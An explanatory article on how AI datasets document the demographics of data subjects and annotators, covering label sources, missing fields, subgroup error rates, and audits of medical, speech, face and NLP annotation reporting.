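# Demographic reporting in AI datasets: missing documentation, changing categories and the case for standard datasheets

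## Whose demographics a dataset can report

Developers train and test AI systems on datasets of photographs, recordings, texts or medical records, often with labels that people have added by hand. Demographic reporting is the part of a dataset's documentation that describes the people involved, using characteristics such as age, sex or gender, race or ethnicity, nationality and first language. Researchers use it to judge whom a dataset represents and to check whether a system works equally well for different groups. This information is often missing, and where it exists, two projects may use categories that do not match.

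### The people behind one entry

FairFace is a public collection of 108,501 photographs of faces, most of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr. One entry contains a photograph and the codes age 6, gender 0 and race 0. These codes mean 50–59, male and East Asian, according to the category lists in *Dataset Card for FairFace*, a documentation page on the dataset- and model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

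In *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), labels such as "East Asian" came from people looking at the photographs, not from the people in them. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at each face and chose a race, a gender and an age band. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, the image went to three more workers, and the researchers discarded it if that group could not agree either. The researchers then trained a model on the resulting labels, ran it on the same photographs, and rechecked by hand the images on which the model and the workers disagreed.

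The person photographed is a data subject, someone whose face, voice, words or records are in a dataset. Each worker is an annotator, someone who labels, rates or ranks items in a dataset or the outputs of a model. The FairFace entry contains three judgements about the data subject and no information about the annotators. Under the question "Who are the annotators?" the card has only the placeholder "More Information Needed", and Kärkkäinen and Joo reported how the workers voted but not who they were. The missing information matters for interpreting the label, because people from different countries may well draw the line between "East Asian" and "Southeast Asian" in different places.

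Text datasets add another group of data subjects, the authors whose words they contain, but a sentence seldom shows its writer the way a photograph shows a face. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), four trained annotators inferred authors' demographics from their posts and profiles. They took age from remarks such as "turning 25 today", gender from pronouns in profiles, first names and selfies, and race mainly from how people looked in their selfies, with phrases like "Latina mom" as support. Annotators have very little evidence about someone who posts no selfies and never mentions a birthday. The demographics of the people an author writes about are a separate matter, since a dataset of posts about women may contain few posts by women.

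A statement like "half of the people were women" is useful only if the reader knows whether it counts the people in the pictures, the people who wrote the text or the people who did the labelling. Some projects distinguish these groups. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people who mostly described themselves. Each annotation includes an anonymous identifier for the annotator and, if the annotator chose to give them, their age, pronouns and ancestry.

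### Attributes and category schemes

The demographic attributes in the FairFace entry are age, gender and race. A category scheme lists the values an attribute may take and the rules for assigning people to them. FairFace's scheme for race has seven values. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census Bureau's categories and added finer groups such as Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian. They counted Latino as a race, though others often treat it as an ethnicity, because they argued that an observer can judge it from a face. They dropped two census categories, Native Americans and Hawaiian and Pacific Islanders, because they had found very few examples, so no photograph in FairFace can carry either label, even if the person in it belongs to one of those groups.

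A dataset's reported demographics depend as much on the rules for assigning people to categories as on the list of categories. FairFace allows one race per face. FHIBE lets a person choose several regions of ancestry, and its creators count that person in each one, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Other face datasets use different categories and rules, which is one reason their figures are hard to compare.

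### Who chose the label

A self-reported label is one the person chose. An ascribed label is one an observer assigned based on the person's appearance, voice or name, and an inferred label is one a model or statistical rule assigned. All three can look the same in a column headed "race".

Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) built the face recognition test in *UFPR-PEs* from videos of Brazilian politicians, who had declared their own race or colour in official election records. One of the categories, *parda*, has no direct equivalent in the American and European lists. The researchers left it untranslated because "mixed-race" would imply something about ancestry that the Brazilian category does not. Two people of the same descent may legitimately declare different categories, so an observer cannot determine a person's choice from family history or a photograph.

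Self-reported demographics can also be unreliable. Diano and colleagues warn that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what politicians declare. Xiang and colleagues' suppliers paid more for people from groups that were hard to recruit, which gave some contributors a reason to misrepresent themselves. The team removed 3,848 images because it suspected that the person submitting them was not the person pictured.

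Annotators assigned FairFace's demographic labels, and some papers that use the dataset reflect this in their wording. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) uses "black-annotated" instead of "Black" as a reminder that an outsider made the judgement.

Inferred labels usually derive from ascribed ones. AffectNet, a set of 420,299 images from internet searches used to train systems to recognise facial expressions, lacks adequate demographic information. In *Biased Heritage* (2025), researchers used a FairFace model to infer the missing labels. They called these labels a proxy for self-reports, which would be ideal, and judged them good enough for studying trends across groups, citing accuracy above 75.4% for race and 92.0% for gender.

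In Kärkkäinen and Joo's tables, the first of those numbers, 75.4%, is the model's accuracy at recognising race among FairFace's non-White faces, in a test with only four races to choose from. For White faces it is 93.7%, so the mistakes fall unevenly across the groups that the labels are supposed to separate. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels Mechanical Turk workers chose, so even a perfect score would show only that the model guesses as those workers did.

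*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used automatic labelling on a very large set of images from the web. It calls its categories "perceived" gender and race, and acknowledges that such labels can misgender people. The labels also largely leave out non-binary people. Visual cues are a poor guide to non-binary gender, and even the human annotators of another image set, FACET, applied that label in fewer than 1% of cases.

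One of the better comparisons of the three sources is in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), which covers 5,670 computer science faculty. The researchers surveyed faculty about their own race and gender, collected labels from observers, and ran software that guesses both from names. When they combined the observers' labels with the name-based ones, the result matched the survey answers for 92% of respondents on race and 98% on gender. This agreement is high but probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose the combining rule for its fit with the survey answers. If the 92% held for the whole list, about 450 people would have a race label different from the one they would choose. The researchers regard the labels as a description of the population, not of how any particular person identifies.

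### What an empty field can mean

Often there is no label from any source, and the reader has to guess why. Nunes, Moreira and Tavares (2026), in *Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets*, reviewed 47 public datasets of people walking, which researchers use to identify people by their gait or to study illness. They found at least one fact about the participants, such as sex (29 datasets) or age (22), in 30 datasets and none in the other 17. Eight of the 11 health datasets included such facts, compared with 19 of the 33 for identifying people. The share of datasets with none is probably larger across the field, because the reviewers excluded those with documentation too thin to classify.

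They entered the 17 as "not reported" and drew no further conclusions from the missing information. They recommend that documentation distinguish between fields that nobody collected, fields that a project collected but did not release, and fields that it left out for ethical reasons. A field can also be blank because someone lost the value while reusing the data after publication.

The plainest case is demographic data that was *never collected*. An image search returns faces without ages or races, and whoever builds a dataset from the results can seldom ask the people pictured. The only way to fill in those fields is to guess, which produces ascribed or inferred labels.

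For FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues recorded height and weight and invited people to disclose disability and pregnancy, but they published only summary statistics for these four attributes. The team could find out how often a system fails on participants who reported a disability, but outsiders can learn only how many there were.

When particular values are withheld on purpose, the reason is often a privacy rule. *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026) uses two hospital databases. One of them, MIMIC, masks ages above 89, which left 121 of 3,353 patients without an exact age. The reported median age of 62.0 is calculated only from the unmasked ages, so it excludes these patients, who are the oldest. Filling the gaps with that median would record people over 89 as 62. The other database, MC-MED, has no such gap because it shifts ages by up to two years and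 caps them at 90.

The line between unreleased and withheld is not sharp, since Xiang and colleagues also had privacy in mind. A stated rule helps readers most, because they can use it to work out who is missing. Such rules reflect a conflict between fairness testing and privacy. In *In the Picture*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) call demographic information essential for testing whether medical systems are fair, but note that even anonymised records carry a risk that someone will re-identify the patients.

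Demographic information can be lost when datasets are reused. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by an overlapping team, examined what happens to medical images on platforms such as Kaggle and Hugging Face, where any user can upload a copy. The original release typically includes age and sex, but the copies often keep only the images and disease labels that machine-learning developers want. Annotators could add ascribed labels to photographs of people afterwards, but the researchers point out that people usually cannot recover this information from a medical scan, so somebody has to trace the copy back to its source.

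Demographics become harder to report as copies of the data accumulate. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, pooled 1,034 public datasets of three-dimensional medical scans, about 565,000 images, and found at least 118,000 pairs of duplicates. Users of such collections commonly have to work out for themselves where the scans came from and which patients the original studies admitted. Because of the duplicates, a count of images by age or sex may also include the same patient several times.

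Using models to fill in missing demographics can hide the fact that they were never recorded. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) pooled 1.1 million skin images, many of which lacked age, gender or skin type, and used a set of models to supply the missing values. Children made up 2.8% of the images that came with an age and 3.0% of the whole set after the models had filled in the rest. The researchers concluded that the unlabelled images were not a hidden source of diversity. The similar percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because if the models learned from the labelled images, they would tend to reproduce the same mix whoever the unlabelled images showed.

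### Measuring errors by group

The main practical use of all these labels is subgroup evaluation, which means measuring a system's error rate separately for each demographic group. For a group *g*,

$$\text{error rate}(g) = \frac{\text{errors on members of } g}{\text{number of members of } g}$$

and an evaluator needs to know who belongs to *g* to obtain either number. Without group labels only the overall rate is available, and it can conceal a great deal. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested a gender classifier that had learned from LFWA+, an earlier face dataset, on faces from 14 combinations of race and gender. Its average accuracy across the 14 was 76.6%. It misclassified 2.6% of the faces that workers had labelled as Black men and 56.8% of those they had labelled as Black women. Labels are not sufficient either, since each group also needs enough members: FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age, pronoun,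 ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each, so in a typical group one extra mistake moves the error rate by 11 percentage points.

Developers who want to run such a test but lack self-reported labels have poor options. Xiang and colleagues observe that researchers in this position tend to guess race and gender from the images, and that another option is not to check.

A datasheet is the natural place to record who chose a label or why a field is empty. In it, a dataset's creators answer questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, uses and upkeep. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelled the idea on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet helps only if people can find it. The creators of CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, released the dataset without a datasheet. Some of them later helped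 to write one, but the *In the Picture* team found no link to it from the original dataset.

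## How often datasets describe the people in them

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI datasets, so the available figures come from audits, in which researchers choose a set of datasets, papers or products and check the documentation of each for details such as age, sex and race. Most audits cover medicine, a handful cover speech, and fewer cover face datasets.

### Medical datasets

The Cancer Imaging Archive, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, is a public collection of scans that many developers use to train models. *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive* (Dulaney and Virostko, 2024) covers all 189 studies the archive held in April 2023. Of the 179 that involved people, 77 had information on sex (43%), 75 on age (42%), 54 on race (30%) and 44 on ethnicity (25%). These shares may be slightly low, because the 179 include eight studies the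 researchers excluded for other reasons, such as not being about cancer.

Breast, lung and brain cancer had the most studies, and 39 of those 66 studies included some demographic information, compared with 44 of the other 113. Dulaney and Virostko also compared the archive's patients with cancer patients across the United States, and found that the share of Black patients was 35.8% lower in the archive. That comparison covers only the 54 studies with information on race, and the racial mix in the other 125 is unknown.

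Singhal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets*, checked 24 datasets. They found an age range for 21, sex for 15, ethnicity for 12 and gender for 6. A blank in their table means only that they did not find that information in the dataset's documentation, website or publications.

Their search method also affects these numbers. They asked five AI chatbots for Alzheimer's datasets and checked the answers by hand. DeepSeek found 20 of the final 24 and ChatGPT found 2. The chatbots mostly returned famous datasets, which tend to have fuller documentation, and that may push the rates up. But the chatbots also missed several datasets built specifically to include under-represented groups, which presumably record ethnicity.

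A third audit looked only at age. Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, traced the 62 public datasets cited in 46 papers at a conference on AI for medical imaging. They found no patient ages for 22 of them (35%). They then tried to work out the share of children in a wider set of public datasets, which takes more detail than an average age. Of the 30 most-cited datasets, 63% had too little information to do this. They also found 16 datasets that reused images from earlier public ones, and in eight of these the creators had dropped ages that the originals included.

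Older audits of eye and skin images found even less demographic data. Chen, Geevarghese and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology*, cite a review of open eye-image datasets in which fewer than 20% had any demographic data, and another of skin cancer images in which 1.3% of the images had a recorded ethnicity. Because the second figure is a share of images, we can infer little from it about how many datasets include ethnicity.

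### Speech, faces and text

Documentation for speech datasets often includes the speakers' gender but rarely much else about them. *Right the docs* (2023) compares nine voice datasets. Gender information was available for eight, though for two it was only in the accompanying paper and for another it could be inferred because there was only one speaker. Accent was available for two datasets, and age and nationality for one each.

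In *Arab Voices*, Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 28 Arabic speech datasets, with gender available for 16 and age for 6. They left annotators' demographics for future work. A dataset counted as reporting gender may report it for only some of its data. MGB-2, for example, contains more than 1,200 hours of Al Jazeera broadcasts, and the balance of men and women is known for its test data but not for its training data.

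A dataset can also have a demographic field that is mostly empty. Common Voice is a Mozilla project in which volunteers record themselves reading sentences and may add their age and gender. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that 98% of speakers in the Pashto collection did not give their gender. In the English collection, age is missing for 36% of the 98,579 speakers, according to *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026). An auditor who checked only whether the fields exist would count both as reported.

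A complete gender field may still leave people out. In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited six speech datasets chosen for their diverse speakers or their use in fairness testing. Speakers had provided their own gender labels in all six, but three have only male and female categories. Transgender and non-binary speakers made up at most 1.4% of any dataset. Fairspeech's creators left out speech from non-binary participants because there was too little of it to give reliable results, which is partly why its gender field looks complete.

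*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 220 speech datasets and examined a random sample of 100 in detail. Only 3% included non-binary speakers, and fewer than 10% were balanced by gender and age. These figures describe who is in the datasets, not how many datasets document this information.

There seems to be no recent count of how many face datasets describe their subjects. The closest is *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021), which covers only age and starts from a list that other researchers had compiled from computing papers. In October 2020, the team could download 31 of the listed datasets. Others were no longer available or did not meet the rules of the team's institution. *About Face* (2021), a survey of face recognition datasets, calls their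 reporting "wildly unstandardized" and describes cases where a dataset's website and paper gave even the number of images differently.

According to *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025), facial expression datasets recorded in controlled settings tend to include age, gender and ethnicity, while those collected automatically have no such labels. *Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (2023) covers emotion datasets more widely, including voice recordings. Most of the papers introducing them did not mention the subjects' ethnic or cultural background, and none mentioned religion, sexual orientation or civil status. Outside medicine and speech, the clearest recent count is still the one by Nunes and colleagues for datasets of people walking.

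For the largest image collections, researchers estimate demographics themselves. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) attempts this for a dataset of links to web images. The researchers sampled about a million links, retrieved 464,161 images and extracted 79,902 usable faces from them. Their estimates therefore describe only the part of the sample that was still online.

None of these audits covers text datasets, so their rates don't measure how often the documentation for text datasets describes the people who wrote the text.

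### Papers and products

Other audits check what researchers wrote about the data they used. *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* (D'Amiano, Cheunkarndee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 cancer studies from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 69 (58%) reported age, 60 (51%) reported sex and six (5%) reported race. The paper's discussion section swaps the age and sex percentages. A study counted as reporting race if it did so for at least one of its training or validation sets, so even those six may have gaps.

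Two of the six studies that reported race used only the categories "White" and "non-White". These two studies included 9,966 of the 15,369 patients in the six studies. They recorded 780 patients only as "non-White", which is 42% of all non-White patients in the six studies. A reader cannot tell how many of these 780 patients were Black, Asian or Hispanic, or check whether a model works for any of those groups.

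*Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) examined 268 papers published in 15 leading eye journals between June 2020 and June 2023. Of these, 122 (45.5%) reported sex, 35 (13.1%) reported gender, and 96 (35.8%) reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. The study also gives a combined figure of 58.6% for "gender or sex", which is the sum of the first two percentages and is correct only if no paper reported both. If every paper that reported gender also reported sex, the combined figure would be 45.5%.

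Few of the papers explained where the labels came from. Of the 74 studies that included US data, 21 reported race, and 10 of those described how they assessed it.

Chen and colleagues reviewed a smaller group of eye studies but separated the data used for training from the data used for testing. They found 37 studies that had tested a total of 27 AI models on new patients. Age was available for the test patients in 29 of the 37 studies, gender in 28, and race or ethnicity in 9. For the training data, age and gender were available for only 7 of the 27 models and race or ethnicity for 2, so a doctor reading one of these studies would often know the age and gender of the test patients but not of the patients whose data trained the model.

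The largest audit, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), collected 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Of the 453 studies that were not about conditions specific to one sex, 366 (81%) gave the number of men and women. Race or ethnicity appeared in 45 of all 545 studies (8%), and in 12 of those 45 the researchers acknowledged that nearly all the patients came from one group.

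The figure for age is 79 of 545 (14%), far below the 58% in oncology. The main reason is probably that Walston and colleagues counted age only when a study split its patients into at least two age groups, so a study that gave only an average age did not qualify.

The files that manufacturers submit to US regulators contain even less demographic information. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* reports that 3.6% of the files for AI devices include race or ethnicity. Hua and colleagues cite a study that found no information on participants' ages for 81.6% of approved devices.

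### Why the rates cannot be averaged

These are the main medical results, with a dash where an audit did not count an attribute:

| Audit | What it counted | Age | Sex or gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dulaney and Virostko | 179 studies in one image archive | 42% | 43% (sex) | 30% race, 25% ethnicity |
| Singhal and colleagues | 24 Alzheimer's datasets | 88% | 63% sex, 25% gender | 50% (ethnicity) |
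| Hua and colleagues | 62 public imaging datasets | 65% | – | – |
| Hua and colleagues | 46 conference papers | 15% | – | – |
| D'Amiano and colleagues | 118 oncology papers | 58% | 51% (sex) | 5% (race) |
| Ong and colleagues | 268 eye papers | – | 46% sex, 13% gender | 36% |
| Chen and colleagues | 37 studies testing eye models | 78% | 76% (gender) | 24% |
| Walston and colleagues | 545 studies testing radiology products | 14% (age groups only) | 81% (sex) | 8% |

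An average of any column would not describe anything real. For example, the two rows from Hua and colleagues cover 46 papers and the 62 datasets those papers used. Ages were available for 40 of the datasets (65%), but only 7 of the papers (15%) gave them. Pooling the two gives 47 out of 108, or 44%, which is far from both figures. A paper with no ages is also weak evidence that its dataset has none, because the paper may have left them out.

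Heavy reuse of the same dataset makes it harder to judge demographic reporting by auditing papers. Singhal and colleagues cite a review of 255 studies that applied AI to brain scans, about 71% of which used the same dataset, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. An audit of those papers would mostly measure how different authors describe one group of patients. Research on products is similarly concentrated. Walston and colleagues found 34 studies of one chest X-ray product, while more than half of the products had only one study each.

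Counting datasets ignores how many people each one includes. In the Cancer Imaging Archive, one lung screening trial accounts for about 26,000 of the 50,091 patients in the studies with demographic information, but it counts as one study out of 179.

The relevant reporting rate depends on what the reader needs it for. Someone choosing training data needs the rate for datasets of that kind, and someone buying a medical product needs the rate for tests of such products. In all the medical audits that counted both, race or ethnicity was reported less often than sex, though the gap varies widely.

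### Whether reporting has improved

Ong and colleagues broke their results down by year:

| Year | Papers | Sex | Gender | Race, ethnicity or ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (June to December) | 28 | 54% | 11% | 46% |
| 2021 | 83 | 40% | 6% | 24% |
| 2022 | 86 | 50% | 17% | 44% |
| 2023 (January to June) | 71 | 44% | 17% | 35% |

Reporting has not improved steadily. For race, ethnicity or ancestry, the differences between years were larger than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.028), but the researchers found no significant difference between any two years. The share fell from 2020 to 2023 but rose from 2021 to 2023. The 2020 figure comes from only 28 papers, so a single paper changes it by almost four percentage points. The combined share was 30% for 2020–21 and 40% for 2022–23, which may reflect an improvement but could still be due to chance.

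The same paper describes a surge in reporting in 2021 among studies with NIH funding, but its numbers conflict. It says 31 of the 43 funded papers that year (72.1%) reported race, yet it counts only 20 papers that reported race, ethnicity or ancestry in the whole 2021 sample, funded or not.

Audits over longer periods show some progress. Dulaney and Virostko found that reporting of sex, age, race and ethnicity in the Cancer Imaging Archive all rose significantly between 2011 and 2023. For radiology products, Walston and colleagues found that the odds of a study including any demographic breakdown rose by about 6.5% with each year of publication. The clearest gain was in age groups, at about 13% a year. There was no clear trend for sex, and a slight downward trend for race or ethnicity was not statistically significant.

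These results are compatible with the lack of change in ophthalmology. A slow rise over a decade would be hard to see in three years of papers, and datasets can become better documented while researchers who use them still leave the details out of their papers. Documentation of face datasets may even have worsened for a time. According to *About Face*, a surprising number of the earlier ones came with a statement of their demographic limits, whereas the skew in the large collections later gathered online went mostly unreported until recently.

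The newest studies in any of these year-by-year comparisons date from 2024, so they cannot show whether reporting has changed since then.

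## How often datasets describe the people who labelled them

The audits described so far mostly count information about data subjects, and less often about annotators, whose judgements also become part of the data. The best count of how often researchers describe their annotators covers papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems to work with human language. A smaller count covers hate speech datasets. Developers of commercial chatbots also collect human ratings, but the closest equivalent for them is an index that scores companies on what they disclose.

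### Why it matters who the annotators are

Annotators often disagree about subjective labels. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, compared four datasets in which people had rated online posts on four- or five-point scales. Annotators were unanimous on 36.3% of posts in the violence dataset, 11.4% in the acceptability dataset and 1.9% in the hate speech dataset. They were unanimous on only 0.5% in the offensiveness dataset, but each post there had about 32 annotators instead of five or six, and larger groups are less likely to be unanimous.

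Some annotators are also much stricter than others. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a dataset in which 348 people marked English tweets as sexist or not. The most lenient annotator called 10.5% of their tweets sexist and the strictest 93.0%, with an average of 41.8%. Part of this range comes from the tweets, since the annotators worked in 58 groups of six, each with its own set of about 57 tweets. But annotators also disagreed about the same tweets, and the share of an annotator's labels that matched their group's majority ranged from 43.5% to 100%.

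It is harder to show that such differences follow demographic lines. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed offensiveness ratings from two datasets and found that no annotator characteristic had an effect that held up on its own. Most of the effects that did hold up came from the wording of the text. In one dataset, however, age mattered in combination with politics. Older conservatives gave lower offensiveness ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals, and the age gap was widest at the political extremes. These opposite effects can cancel out in an analysis of age alone, and researchers cannot detect them in a dataset that reports annotators' ages but not their politics.

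In *P1SCO* (2026), a dataset of social media content, men assigned more labels per item than women and chose a different mix of labels. The differences were modest and varied by platform, with the weakest on Instagram.

Some projects consider demographic background when choosing annotators. For the Arabic sexism dataset in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), researchers picked three annotators per dialect, all from the community that speaks it, and included at least one woman in each group. Annotators within the same group still disagreed. In one group, the share of comments that each annotator labelled sexist ranged from 33.2% to 55.3%.

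Most datasets merge the individual labels into one, usually by majority vote. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, argue that this suppresses the views of minority groups, sometimes including the group that a post attacks. They also cite evidence that annotators with negative beliefs about a group are less likely to label speech against it as hateful. Two different panels of annotators could therefore give the same post different final labels, and the labels alone would not show why.

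Chatbot developers also ask annotators to choose the best of several answers to the same prompt, then train the model towards the preferred answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer an answer that affirms their faith and others a secular one. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each of whom chose between four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Preferences varied widely within every country, so an annotator's nationality is a poor guide to which answer they would choose.

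### What NLP papers report

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, studied papers from 2018 to 2025 in six venues associated with the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and kept the 1,603 papers in which people had annotated something. They counted annotation tasks instead of papers, because a single paper may have experts label a dataset and crowd workers rate a model's output. They defined a task as annotation of the same data under the same instructions, and found 2,667 tasks.

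A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the papers and filled in a form with 26 categories for each task, such as how the researchers recruited annotators, what they paid them and whether the paper gives their ages. To test this, 12 people coded 41 papers (72 tasks) by hand and settled their disagreements through discussion. The model matched their final answers 79.9% of the time, while two people working independently matched each other 79.2% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.606 for the model and 0.585 for the people.

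The model was therefore only moderately consistent, about the same as a human coder. Alpha was 0.858 for whether a paper reports age and 0.872 for gender, but 0.597 for education and 0.529 for country of residence. It was 1.000 for political orientation, but this shows little because none of the hand-coded papers reported it. The test may also have been easier than the real job, because the team had left out 20 of the 61 papers it started with, including some where the coders could not agree on how many tasks there were.

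The results for annotators' demographics were as follows:

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 6 (0.8%) | 138 (7.3%) |
| Gender | 8 (1.0%) | 157 (8.3%) |
| Country of origin | 4 (0.5%) | 56 (2.9%) |
| Country of residence | 91 (11.9%) | 280 (14.7%) |
| Education | 170 (22.2%) | 894 (47.0%) |
| Political orientation | 1 (0.1%) | 14 (0.7%) |

Reporting of annotators' age and gender rose eight- or ninefold from almost nothing, but each was still missing from more than nine in ten tasks in the later period. Papers described the mechanics of annotation much more often. Across the whole period, 90.4% of tasks had information on recruitment, 86.5% on the annotators' expertise and 86.0% on the number of items. Only 24.0% had information on how well the annotators knew the language they were judging.

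The education figures are misleading because the model was instructed to count education as reported whenever the annotators were experts, even if the paper never mentioned a degree or field of study. Tasks with expert annotators rose from 147 in the first period to 708 in the second. If the model followed the rule consistently, subtracting these tasks leaves 23 with education reported in the first period (3.0%) and 186 in the second (9.8%). Some papers with expert annotators surely did describe their education, so the true rates lie between these and the ones in the table. About 18 of the 25 percentage points of apparent improvement match the growth in expert annotation. Over the same years, the share of tasks using crowd workers fell from 46.7% to 25.0%, so much of the rise may reflect a change in who labels the data rather than better reporting.

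The rule for country of residence was also generous, accepting indirect evidence such as a mention that the annotators worked at an American university. The age and gender rows are the most trustworthy in the table because the model had to find actual values for them.

These rates are probably somewhat high for NLP as a whole, since papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract may well document it better. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their set of such papers with 3,000 randomly chosen papers, of which 1,085 involved annotation. Where the two samples differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points, and neither sample's rates were consistently higher. The researchers therefore advise against using the rates as estimates for the whole field.

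Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce one paper's description of its annotators as an example of thorough reporting. The 14 annotators, recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork, labelled online attacks in Indonesian and other languages. Eleven were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one declined to say. Ten were women and four were men; eight were aged 18–29 and six were 30–39. The paper also gives their ethnicity and languages. Kunilovskaya and colleagues describe their own 12 coders more briefly, as five women and seven men from Italy, Germany, India, China and Russia, and give their academic positions but not their ages.

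### The Reportage Score

To compare years and kinds of research, the team combined the details into a Reportage Score. For an annotation task *t*,

$$\text{Reportage Score}(t) = \frac{|R_t|}{|A_t|}$$

where $A_t$ is the set of details that apply to the task and $R_t$ is the set of those that the paper reports. A score of 0.5 means that the paper reports half of what it could have.

Ten details, including recruitment, training, education and pay, apply to every task. Six others count only when they are relevant and do not repeat information given elsewhere. For instance, a task with a single annotator is not marked down for omitting how well annotators agreed. The last five, which are age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation, count only for tasks about subjective language, such as labelling sexism, humour or political stance.

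Suppose 15 details apply to a translation-rating task and the paper reports six of them, for a score of 6/15, or 0.40. A paper on sexism that reports the same six, but none of the five demographic details that also apply to it, scores 6/20, or 0.30. This affects the study's finding that papers on subjective language do not score consistently higher than others, because up to five more details apply to those papers and they must report more details in total to get the same score.

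About a fifth of the 2,667 tasks concern subjective language. A paper on any of the other tasks could add its annotators' ages and genders without changing its score.

Throughout the period, tasks in which people judged a model's output scored lower than tasks in which people built a dataset. Judging model output was also the most common use of the labels, with 380 tasks in the first four years and 1,043 in the next four.

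Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective language report annotators' age, gender, countries of origin and residence, and political orientation, similar to what guidelines for data statements have recommended since 2018. They also advise researchers not to collect sensitive details they do not need.

### Did the ACL checklist help?

In 2022, ACL venues introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors questions about their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting changed at that point, using a method called an interrupted time series. It fits one trend line to the years before an event and another to the years after:

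$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{time} + \beta_2\,\text{post} + \beta_3\,(\text{time} \times \text{post})$$

The variable "post" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the yearly change before the checklist, $\beta_2$ is any sudden jump when it arrived, and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope afterwards. We would expect $\beta_2$ to be clearly positive if the checklist had worked quickly, and $\beta_3$ to be if it had worked gradually.

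Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. The fitted line steps up modestly in 2022, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Scores then rose more slowly than they had before 2022.

This does not show that the checklist failed. The method compares the later scores with a straight-line continuation of the earlier trend, and there is little reason to expect a score capped at 1 to keep rising at the same rate. Some of the checklist's effect may have come before 2022. ACL based its checklist on one that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced in 2021, and reporting for some kinds of annotation rose sharply around that year. ACL venues then adopted the rules on different schedules, so 2022 is only an approximate starting point.

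There was also no comparison group of similar venues without a checklist. The closest substitute is a comparison between the conferences themselves. ACL's annual conference and its North American counterpart, NAACL, started with low scores that rose quickly before 2022, while EMNLP, another large conference, scored fairly high throughout. All three then levelled off at similar scores. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have made practice more uniform, although the two lower-scoring conferences were already catching up.

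A change in the kind of research does not fully explain the slowdown either. Studies that evaluate models report less and became much more common after 2022, which would lower the average, but scores for tasks that build datasets levelled off at about the same time.

The test is weak evidence about demographics in particular, because most of them count towards the score for only a fifth of the tasks. Reporting of age and gender was much higher in 2022–2025 than in 2018–2021, but comparing two four-year blocks cannot show whether the rise began with the checklist.

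### Hate speech datasets

Researchers who build hate speech datasets have a strong reason to describe their annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 datasets of hate speech, harassment and other abusive text in 36 languages. The datasets came from a public catalogue, with newer ones added from literature searches in early 2025.

No annotator demographics could be found for 78 of the datasets (58%). Age and gender were each available for 33 (24%), language for 32 (24%), and education for 18 (13%). Another 18 had nationality or other information about location. Sexual orientation was available for six and political leanings for three, although both could plausibly affect whether someone sees a post as hateful.

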